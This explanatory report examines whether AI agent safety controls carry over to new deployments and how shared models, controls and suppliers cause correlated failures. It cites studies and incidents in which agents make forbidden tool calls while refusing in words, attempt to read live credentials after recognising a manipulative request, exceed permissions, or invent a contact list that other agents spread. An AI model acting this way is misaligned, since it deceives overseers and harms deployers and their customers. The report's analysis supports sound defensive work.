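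MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by how much they can do on their own. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick approval process, while those at higher levels need an impact assessment or a design review. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and wants it in place before allowing agents at the highest levels. By default, agents built into other companies' products may act only inside those products. A restrictive default is easiest to justify for these agents because MSD didn't build them and can't fully test them.

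Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines adjustable settings with a small set of controls that always stay on. By default it can read files freely but must ask before editing them or running shell commands. Users and organisations can relax these settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, or tighten them where the agent can reach passwords or live systems. CodeBuddy monitors for suspicious commands in either case. If a developer has allowed a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds a step that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This addresses a problem with broad allow rules in Claude Code, where permission to run one useful Python script can become permission to run anything.

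Anthropic also designed Claude Code's automated check never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation, even if the user asks. A company can add its own entries to the list. The ban is weaker than a network block that works in every mode, because a user who is determined to send the data can switch to another mode or run the command by hand. It still has some value, because the user has to take a deliberate step and can't send the data merely by wording a request loosely.

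OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run through apps such as Telegram and Slack, takes the opposite approach. It launched with few security controls, and IMDA describes its settings as "permissive by default". IMDA's advice includes restricting who can message the agent, giving it its own identity and login details, and testing that forbidden actions fail. Each deployer has to do this work separately, and one who skips a step goes without that protection. If OpenClaw's makers had restricted these settings from the start, careless deployers would have been much safer, though careful ones would have spent perhaps an hour loosening the settings that got in their way.

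Adjustable defaults can still weaken as exceptions build up. Suppose that each month a company adds 100 agents and grants ten permanent exceptions. After two years it has 240 exceptions, and the people who asked for many of them will have moved to other jobs. If exceptions instead expire after three months and none are renewed, the number levels off at 30. If the company added ten times as many agents and granted exceptions at the same rate, it would level off at 300, which a small team could still review. IMDA recommends time limits on agents' permissions in general. In CodeBuddy, approval for edits lasts for a single session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent.

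Expiry dates help only if people think before they renew an exception. Somebody who receives 100 renewal requests a month, nearly all of them harmless, may approve them as automatically as people approve permission prompts. A company could reduce this risk by letting unused exceptions lapse without asking anyone. It would then send a renewal request only when agents still rely on an exception, and the person who reviews it would have to explain the decision.

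## Whether a control that worked in one deployment works in the next

The third premise in the case for inheritance is that a control which protected earlier deployments will also protect a new one. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket relied on a similar assumption. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rocket's loss to software from Ariane 4, where it had never caused such a failure. Two identical guidance units measured the rocket's movement and had a function that aligned their sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function, but the project kept it "for commonality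 reasons".

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed exceeded a limit in the software. Engineers had protected four of the seven numbers that could cause such an error, but not this one, because they believed it would stay well within the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then treated error data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

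The rule that shut down the units was itself a safety control. It makes sense when one unit has a random hardware fault and the other can take over, but it can't help when both run the same flawed software.

The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' requirements, so nobody tested the units against it. According to the board, a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the problem. The software had worked well before, but on a rocket that gained speed more slowly.

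### A rule for reusing parts

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a part, such as a chip or a piece of software, without knowing which car it will go into. The standard calls this a "safety element out of context". The supplier must write down its assumptions about the car. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives timing limits and electrical characteristics as examples. A safety manual then explains how the carmaker must install, configure and test the part.

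The carmaker has to verify that the assumptions hold in its own design, as Xefracert's *SEooC* explains. According to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, software can also come with tests that the carmaker reruns after installation to check that it still behaves identically. Under this procedure, the Ariane 4 software would have come with a stated maximum horizontal speed, and somebody would have had to compare that limit with Ariane 5's flight path.

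Controls on agents depend on assumptions too. Claude Code's automated check, for instance, relies on blocked agents finding another way to do their task. A new deployment may have different tools, data, instructions, users or languages. Its model may have had further training, and its mistakes may do more damage. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these changes.

### The same request with and without tools

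Developers mostly train and test refusals in conversation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals persist when a model can act. They built 384 sets of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set had a chat version, a version that gave the model tools for actions such as wire transfers, and a version with both tools and added pressure. They used fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was forbidden, for example because it lacked a required approval.

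The table shows the results for five open models without the added pressure. The last column is a calculation from the published totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, after refusing in chat | Forbidden call, after not refusing in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
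| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals in chat carried over partly to tool use. Every model was less likely to make a forbidden tool call if it had refused the same request in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen. Command-R did best mainly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden.

The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so both the wording and the setting changed. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoided this problem by using identical prompts and also found many more violations when the model had tools.

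Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. A weakened tendency to refuse therefore explains some of the gap, but strengthening it does little to make the remaining calls safer.

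### New instructions and new kinds of work

A deployer who uses a well-trained model still writes its instructions, and these can matter a great deal. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were leading in February 2026 across 17,420 runs, most of which tried to get the model to misuse sensitive data. The instructions ended neutrally, with a reminder to check that actions were authorised, or with encouragement to use tools freely.

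GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the reminder, 31% with neutral instructions, and 16% with encouragement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 95% to 74%. An instruction like "use all available tools" can undo much of the protection a deployer inherited, though few deployers would think of it as a safety setting.

The kind of work mattered too. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of runs about employment and 49% of runs about computer infrastructure. At those rates, a company that tested its agent on staff records and then moved it to server maintenance would see failures rise from 2% to 51%.

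A model can improve its score by making no tool calls, and Claude made none in 74% of neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The scoring was also strict, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. The results are better evidence of how much behaviour changes between settings than of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

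Even with the reminder, the model refused in words but still attempted the forbidden action in 219 runs, about 5%. If a company reused its chatbot's monitor on an agent and the monitor read only the agent's messages, the company would record those runs as safe.

Separate filters have similar trouble. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions. It wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless cases on both sets. The hijacking test seems to have used only 35 planted instructions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 70%, still well below 85%.

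General language models seem to adapt better than specialised checks. In *AgentTrust* (2026), handwritten rules were right on only 48% of unfamiliar cases, while a strong general model was right on about 85%. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that filters trained on short conversations did poorly on long records of agents' work, with one catching fewer than 10% of the unsafe ones. A spending cap, by contrast, doesn't have to recognise danger, so it works in any deployment where all payments go through it.

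### New languages, new users and higher stakes

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Cartagena and Teixeira compared languages, so their results don't show how well these safeguards work in other languages. For example, one of Gupta and colleagues' scoring rules flags actions whose text contains words such as "evade" or "bypass". A company that used the same rule as a control in Portugal would miss the Portuguese equivalents.

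A change in users can also break a safeguard. According to Reid and colleagues, developers train most models to talk to one person at a time, so a model cannot reliably track which information belongs to whom. They cite research in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. An assistant that works safely for one manager could leak salaries when a team starts using it.

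A control can also work as well in a new deployment as it did before and still not be good enough there. A check that misses 11% of harmful actions may be acceptable for £40 refunds, but the same miss rate could kill people if a hospital used the check for an agent that changes drug doses. Reid and colleagues point out more generally that the same kind of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

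### Further training

Companies often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. This can weaken safe behaviour even when every example is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web browsing or programming tasks and then gave them harmful tasks.

After training on browsing, Llama-3.1-8B completed 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and refused 8%, down from 32%. Some of the increase in completions reflects greater ability, since its success on harmless web tasks also rose from 2% to 22%. Qwen2.5-7B completed 57% of harmful web tasks after training, up from 14%, even though it refused more of them. In programming, all five models tested refused less after training and completed more harmful tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, completed 78%, up from 50%.

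The cause may not matter much to a deployer. If a model used to be too incompetent to complete harmful tasks, that provided some protection, which training can remove.

The effect of further training on a model's safety varies, so a result from one case can't be assumed to hold in another. *SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model and training subject, and 15 of the trained models refused less than their originals. Results for medical training are more mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was consistently safer than its originals, while three others were less safe.

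Screening harmful actions out of training data may not prevent harmful behavior. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training on artificial records of tool use raised the rate at which a model leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to about 24%. Removing the harmful actions from the records before training made no meaningful difference. The model showed no scheming in other tests, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the change.

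The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the conclusion can depend on which safety test and automated grader a researcher chooses. Fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently, and graders are unreliable on such answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating both the training and the testing several times, which few small deployers could afford.

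### What developers disclose

A deployer who wants to follow the car industry's procedure needs something like a safety manual for the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published safety information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders.

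Results for the underlying model are a poor substitute for results on the agent itself, because they don't cover the tools and permissions the agent adds. Companies that sell tools for building agents mostly publish security certificates and leave the guardrails to their customers. HubSpot, for example, had its agent platform tested for security weaknesses but didn't publish the methods or results.

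Companies may have run tests that don't appear in the index, which covers only what they made public or confirmed by email. Only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some companies may share results privately with large customers, but a small business choosing an agent from public documents usually can't find out what conditions the agent's safeguards depend on.

### One claims agent in three settings

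Deployments also differ in who controls the other agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules. In *open environments*, no one has authority over all the agents, and any common standards are voluntary.

Suppose an insurer has an agent that sorts claims and passes them to a second agent for assessment. The insurer then joins a platform where garages' agents submit repair quotes. Later it lets policyholders' personal agents file claims over the internet.

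| Control | Only the insurer's agents | Garages' agents on a shared platform | Policyholders' agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fields for each claim, such as date and amount | The insurer sets them | The platform has to require them | The insurer can only reject claims that ignore them |
| A full log of each claim | Complete | Stops at the garage's agent unless the platform keeps a shared log | Covers only the insurer's side |
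| Shutting down a faulty agent | Immediate | The platform or the garage has to do it | The insurer can only block the sender, who may return under another name |
| Testing all the agents together | Possible | Requires the garages' cooperation | Impossible, because the agents aren't known in advance |
| A £1,000 cap on automatic payments | Works | Works | Works for each payment, but not against many small false claims |

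The cap lasts longest because it acts on the insurer's own payment system. The controls that depend on power over the other agent weaken as soon as someone else runs that agent. Incentives also change, because a garage earns more when its agent submits a higher quote. A check that the insurer tuned on honest mistakes, like those its first two agents might make, may miss inflated quotes.

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a new tier through its own deployment decisions. But they also warn that an insurer's customer may start using an agent in a channel built for people. The insurer would then be dealing with an agent it doesn't govern, possibly without knowing it, while its controls were still designed for dealing with a human.

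### Is an imperfect control better than none?

Those who think controls carry over to new deployments can accept all this evidence and reply that a less effective control still helps. Suppose agents in a new deployment attempt ten harmful actions a day, and a check that caught 85% of such actions elsewhere catches only 54% there. Then an average of 4.6 harmful actions a day get through, compared with 1.5 at the earlier catch rate and ten without the check.

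Cartagena and Teixeira's results support this reply. The reminder about authorisation helped all six models. Software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data also reduced leaks in all six, by 6 to 31 percentage points with neutral instructions, though it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

Critics can answer that an inherited control may lead people to skip an assessment they would otherwise have done. The Ariane board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the guidance units. Cartagena and Teixeira describe similar reasoning by a model. Claude recognised a request as manipulative but then tried to read four passwords and keys for live systems, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls were on in that run and blocked the attempt, but nothing would have blocked it in the runs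 without them.

How much this matters depends on how well the inherited control works. Suppose an assessment would lead a team to narrow the agent's permissions, cutting harmful attempts from ten a day to three. With the inherited control but no assessment, 4.6 of the ten daily attempts would get through. With the assessment but no inherited control, all three remaining attempts would get through, and with both, 1.4 would.

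Suppose inheriting the check made every team skip the assessment. The company would then be worse off on average only if more than 77% of its teams would otherwise have done one, which seems unlikely given how few companies report mature governance of their agents. But if the check caught only 10% of harmful actions in the new setting, like the worst filter in *AgentDoG*, the threshold would fall to 14%. So the reply is convincing for controls that transfer reasonably well but weak for those that barely transfer, and a company can't tell which kind it has without testing.

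### Retesting what changed

A workable compromise is to let every new deployment inherit the control at once, record what the control assumes, and retest it wherever an assumption no longer holds. For the insurer's automated check, the record might look like this:

| What the check assumes | Change that breaks the assumption | What to retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims are in English | The insurer opens a French branch | Catch rate and false alarms on French claims |
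| The agent can read claims but not pay them | Someone grants it payment access | Forbidden payments, by looking at actions and not just messages |
| The model has had no further training | The insurer fine-tunes it on past claims | Refusals and harmful actions, before and after |
| Other agents belong to the insurer | Garages' agents join | Misleading quotes and attempts to give the agent instructions |

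The retest can be fairly small if it only has to detect a large drop in the catch rate. Suppose the insurer runs 40 realistic harmful cases and investigates if the check catches fewer than 29. If the true catch rate is still 85%, this would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 54%, the test would miss the drop less than 2% of the time. As with car parts, the team that built the check could supply the cases with it, but someone would have to adapt them to the new setting.

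The amount of testing then depends on how many deployments break a recorded assumption, rather than on the total number of deployments. If only ten of a company's 100 new agents break one, the company needs to run 400 test cases instead of 4,000.

A list of assumptions can be wrong or incomplete. Ariane's engineers considered whether the number that caused the failure could grow too large, and wrongly concluded that it could not. The board therefore recommended full simulations with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible, and explicit limits on use. For the insurer, that means running the whole agent on recent claims, with its actual tools and instructions but payments switched off, before it handles live claims.

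The deployer may not know about some changes. If a platform replaces the underlying model, every recorded assumption about that model could immediately be out of date. The insurer would need advance notice from the platform, or the option to stay on the old version until it has rerun its tests.

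## When one flaw reaches many customers at once

When a platform replaces the model behind an insurer's agents, it often switches its other customers at the same time. If the new model mishandles a certain kind of claim, every insurer on the platform will start mishandling it at once. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many deployments fail at the same time because they share a model, a control or a supplier.

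Suppose 1,000 deployments each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, they average one failure a day, and more than five fail on only about one day in 1,700. A team that can handle five failures a day will almost never fall behind. If all 1,000 fail on the same day and none fail on the other 999, the average is still one a day, but the team needs 200 days to handle them all.

Failures also cost more when they arrive together. In an earlier example, each failure cost £200 immediately and £100 for every day it lasted. If 1,000 failures occur independently and the team deals with each one within a day, they cost about £300,000. If they all arrive together, the average failure lasts 100 days and the total is about £10 million. The £10 million figure assumes that each failure needs its own repair, which isn't always true of a shared flaw.

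Inheritance deliberately gives many deployments the same controls, and critics can object that it spreads the controls' mistakes along with their benefits. If 1,000 companies write their own refund caps, some caps will be wrong, but in different ways and on different days, whereas a mistake in a single inherited cap affects every company. Three incidents in business software show how a flaw can reach many customers through a shared control, a shared supplier, or a platform that fails to keep its customers separate.

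### The update that crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a new detection rule, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the rule 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

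CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The rule required 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the list and Windows crashed. Tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position. Four earlier rules did too, and they had caused no trouble. A separate program checked each rule before release, but it was also written for 21 pieces of information, so it approved the faulty rule.

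CrowdStrike had safeguards that could have contained the damage, but didn't apply them to detection rules. It released new versions of the main program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. A customer running an older version could therefore get the faulty rule as soon as everyone else.

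Customers could see for themselves that their machines had crashed. Withdrawing the rule protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online after five days and about 99% after ten. Those shares include machines that never crashed, so the affected ones probably recovered more slowly.

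### A supplier with everyone's keys

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to their Salesforce records. Salesloft, which runs Drift, held the digital keys for these connections, so an intruder who got into its systems could use the keys of many companies. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations.

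Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the stolen keys to copy customers' data from 8 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the keys that connected Drift to Salesforce, nearly five months after the intrusion began and 12 days after the thefts started.

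News of the theft took longer to reach the companies affected. By 17 August, the thieves had taken the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure provider (Cloudflare, 2025). Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, and it told its own customers on 2 September. Some of those customers had included passwords or keys in their support requests, so a break-in at a supplier they may never have heard of put their systems at risk. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access keys in the stolen text, replaced them, and saw no sign of misuse.

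The first warnings were also too narrow. Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised all Drift customers to treat every key stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The controls protecting Salesloft's store of keys failed. Its customers' own controls offered little protection because the intruder had valid keys. Monitoring the chat agent's conversations probably wouldn't have helped either, since the theft didn't require the agent to do anything unusual.

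### Data that crossed between customers

In the third incident, the platform failed to keep its customers' data separate. Asana, which makes project management software, released a connector on 1 May 2025 that let customers' AI tools work with their Asana data. UpGuard (2025), citing Asana's notice, reports that a bug could have exposed other organisations' information to users of the connector. Asana found the bug on 4 June, 34 days after the release, and took the connector offline the same day. It estimated that the bug had affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

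Asana told those customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies the company's status messages, shows that on 5 June Asana described the outage as maintenance. Nothing indicates that anyone exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to find and delete any data that wasn't theirs, and they could have started earlier had they known.

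Only Asana could inspect or repair the separation between tenants. A customer could have checked every permission it had given its own agents and found nothing wrong.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several developers may not protect a company from shared flaws, because different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this happens. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

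Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Changing supplier may therefore help less as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes, but an applicant whom one model misjudged had a good chance of being rejected by the others.

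Later studies estimate how much a panel of models is worth. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always wrong together, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

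*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured models that compared pairs of answers, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured models that made forecasts:

| Panel | Members | Worth in independent members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: leading models | 6 | 1.9 |
| The same six plus five open-weight models | 11 | 3.8 |
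| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*: copies of one model | 10 | 1.4 |
| Ten different models, calculated from their average correlation | 10 | 2.2 |

Adding the open-weight models doubled the value of the leading panel because models from different groups shared fewer errors than models from the same group. But a more varied panel isn't always more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

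A safety check can block an action whenever any model flags it, rather than taking a majority vote, so only one model has to detect the danger. But a false alarm from any model also blocks the action, so a company with 15 checking models could stop a lot of harmless work.

How much correlation researchers find depends partly on the baseline they compare it with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that no baseline is neutral, because some questions are harder than others and even unrelated models tend to fail on the hard ones. The baseline also matters for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for all three models, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated.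 If three forecasters gave every event a chance close to 50%, the correlation between their errors would be close to 1.

For the number of failures that get through, it doesn't matter why two checks make the same mistake. Suppose each of two checks misses 11% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1.2%. If p is the miss rate and ρ the correlation, the share that both miss is

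p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.4, both checks miss about 5.1% of harmful actions. If agents attempt 100 harmful actions a day and both checks examine all of them, about five get through instead of one. That is still fewer than the 11 that would get past a single check.

The right remedy depends on why models make the same mistakes. A model from another developer may catch mistakes that come from one company's training, but it won't help much with cases that are hard for every model. The 0.4 comes from studies of judging text, so the figure for agents' actions could be quite different. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) advises measuring how models behave on the failures that matter instead of counting their providers.

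Shared errors also make a model too lenient when it checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. This may partly explain why Claude Code's check missed a larger share of Claude's real oversteps than of artificial leaks, although the real cases were also more ambiguous.

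### Errors that agents pass on

Agents that work together can also spread mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent makes an error, the next accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often grow at each step. The risk is higher when agents communicate in free text or share a model, and when nobody compares the final result with the original task.

One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake from spreading.

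*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how the arrangement of agents affects the spread of a false statement. Researchers planted the statement in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In a chain, it spread one agent at a time. When a central agent handed out work to the others, the share jumped as soon as the central agent adopted the statement. In one such system, most of the spread happened by the second step.

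An agent is also more likely to adopt an error it hears from several other agents. If each agent that repeats the error has an independent 20% chance of convincing another agent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%.

In real tasks, an agent's error can go unseen for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom, with a range of two to eight. The agents gave a wrong answer in 72 runs and no answer in the other 23. A wrong answer is often worse than none, because the user may act on it.

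All 95 runs failed, so the study can't show how often agents catch each other's errors, but it does suggest that they miss chances to. About 90% of the failed runs by Magentic-One, the five-agent system mentioned earlier, contained evidence against the error, but the agents didn't use it. An extra check between steps could have looked for such contradictions.

Cascades between agents are probably a smaller problem for most companies now than shared controls and suppliers. Reid and colleagues consulted companies including insurers, banks and online marketplaces, and found that as of mid-2026 few had deliberately connected their agents. The main exceptions were coding agents that start helper agents. But agents can also affect each other through shared documents and calendars without anyone planning it. The imaginary contact list, for example, spread through a shared folder, which most offices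 have.

### Limiting how far a flaw can spread

After the crashes, CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. In a *staged release*, a change goes to a small group first and reaches others only if nothing goes wrong. If the faulty rule had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, and CrowdStrike had reacted in the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

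Staged releases work best for failures that appear quickly. Asana needed 34 days to find its bug, so a release in four weekly stages would have reached every customer before then. Rare failures are also hard to spot in a small group. At the company whose agents attempt ten harmful actions among 500,000 a day, 1% of the traffic contains one harmful attempt every ten days. If a new version of the automated check missed twice as many of these attempts as the old one, the company might need months to notice. On a platform with 1,000 such customers, the first 1% of traffic would contain 100 harmful attempts a day, so sharing a control can make its flaws easier to find.

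Quickly returning to the previous version, known as rollback, limits further damage but can't undo what has already happened. If faulty agents have sent emails or paid refunds, someone still has to repair the damage, as with the crashed machines. For long tasks, Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that people can return agents to an earlier state, but this can reverse only changes within the company's control.

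Companies also need emergency stops that don't shut down more than necessary. During the Drift incident, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, although nobody had found malicious activity there, so customers could no longer exchange records between the two systems. That was a reasonable precaution while the extent of the break-in was unclear, but it interrupted work that later turned out to be safe. Separate stops for each customer and each connection would let a platform choose which ones to shut off. After its bug, Asana let each customer decide when to reconnect. Emergency stops should also work when the main system is overloaded, unlike Waymo's hotline for first responders, which slowed down in the same surge as its cars' requests.

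Using different suppliers reduces the number of companies that one break-in can affect, but doesn't necessarily reduce the average number affected each year. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, and 1,000 companies use the same one. On average, 20 companies a year are affected, but all 1,000 are affected together about once in 50 years. If the companies are spread evenly over ten equally secure suppliers, the average is still 20. The chance of at least one break-in each year rises to 18%, but each one affects only 100 companies. Responders can handle that more easily, provided the smaller suppliers are as secure as the large one.

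Suppliers that look separate may also depend on the same service. On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare disrupted Asana's agent connector for three hours and affected about 100 users, according to Asana (2025). A company with a second connector as a backup could have lost both if the backup also relied on Cloudflare.

Limits for each tenant reduce the damage even before anyone understands the flaw. For example, a cap on how many records a connector can read in a day would restrict what a thief could copy with a valid key. But losses can still add up across tenants. If 1,000 shops used the refund agent from the earlier example, each with a daily limit of £15,000, a shared fault could still pay out £15 million in a day. The platform would need its own alarm for an unusual rise in refunds across all shops, since no single shop could see it.

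### When one repair for everyone is worth the risk

When customers share a control, one repair can also protect them all. In October 2025, ServiceNow fixed a critical flaw in its AI platform that could have let an outsider impersonate a customer's users. According to *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, ServiceNow installed the fix itself on systems it hosted. Companies that ran the software themselves, and some hosted customers with unusual configurations, received updates to install.

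ServiceNow published its advisory on 12 January 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026). By then, most hosted customers had been safe for at least ten weeks, but any company that hadn't installed the update was still exposed when the flaw became public. Similarly, Salesloft could cancel the keys it managed centrally for Drift customers, but customers who had set up certain other connections had to cancel the keys for those connections themselves.

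Whether sharing a control is better depends on how common the flaw would have been otherwise and how much of the damage a quick repair can prevent. Suppose a flaw in a shared control costs each of 1,000 deployments £100 a day. The platform finds it after ten days and repairs it everywhere at once, for a total cost of £1 million. If each company had its own copy of the flawed control and took another 30 days on average to install the repair, the total would be £4 million.

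If the companies had built different controls and only 10% of them had the flaw, the total would be £400,000. In this example, sharing a control is cheaper when more than 25% of the separate controls would have had the flaw anyway. If the flaw also does £5,000 of damage to each deployment immediately, the threshold rises to 67%, because a fast repair can't prevent that damage.

The comparison should also include the other flaws that companies would introduce when building their own controls. If they averaged more than one equally serious flaw each, sharing the platform's controls would lead to less damage, even if all the damage was immediate. Inexperienced deployers would probably make more mistakes than the platform, so they have more to gain from inheriting its controls than a company with a strong security team does.

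These totals leave out the strain on people who have to respond to problems at many customers at once. That strain is small when one central repair ends the problem, as with a filter that has been missing some private data. It can be severe when every customer has to recover separately, as after the CrowdStrike update. The case for keeping controls separate is therefore strongest for controls that can do immediate damage themselves, such as a rule that, if faulty, makes every customer's agents delete files.

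A platform can keep much of both advantages by rolling back to an earlier version everywhere at once but releasing anything new in stages. Urgent repairs are difficult because they are also new. CrowdStrike's faulty rule was meant to detect a new kind of attack quickly, and a platform that skips the stages for its most urgent repairs takes the same risk.

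## Which rules and company policies respond to scale

A platform that shares one control among 1,000 customers has more reason to test it than a platform with ten, but few rules require it to test more. Most rules on AI create more work as use grows but don't become stricter. For example, a company that has to log every action keeps ten times as many records when its agents take ten times as many actions. Rules that take effect or become stricter at a certain size are much rarer.

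### Company policies depend on what a model can do

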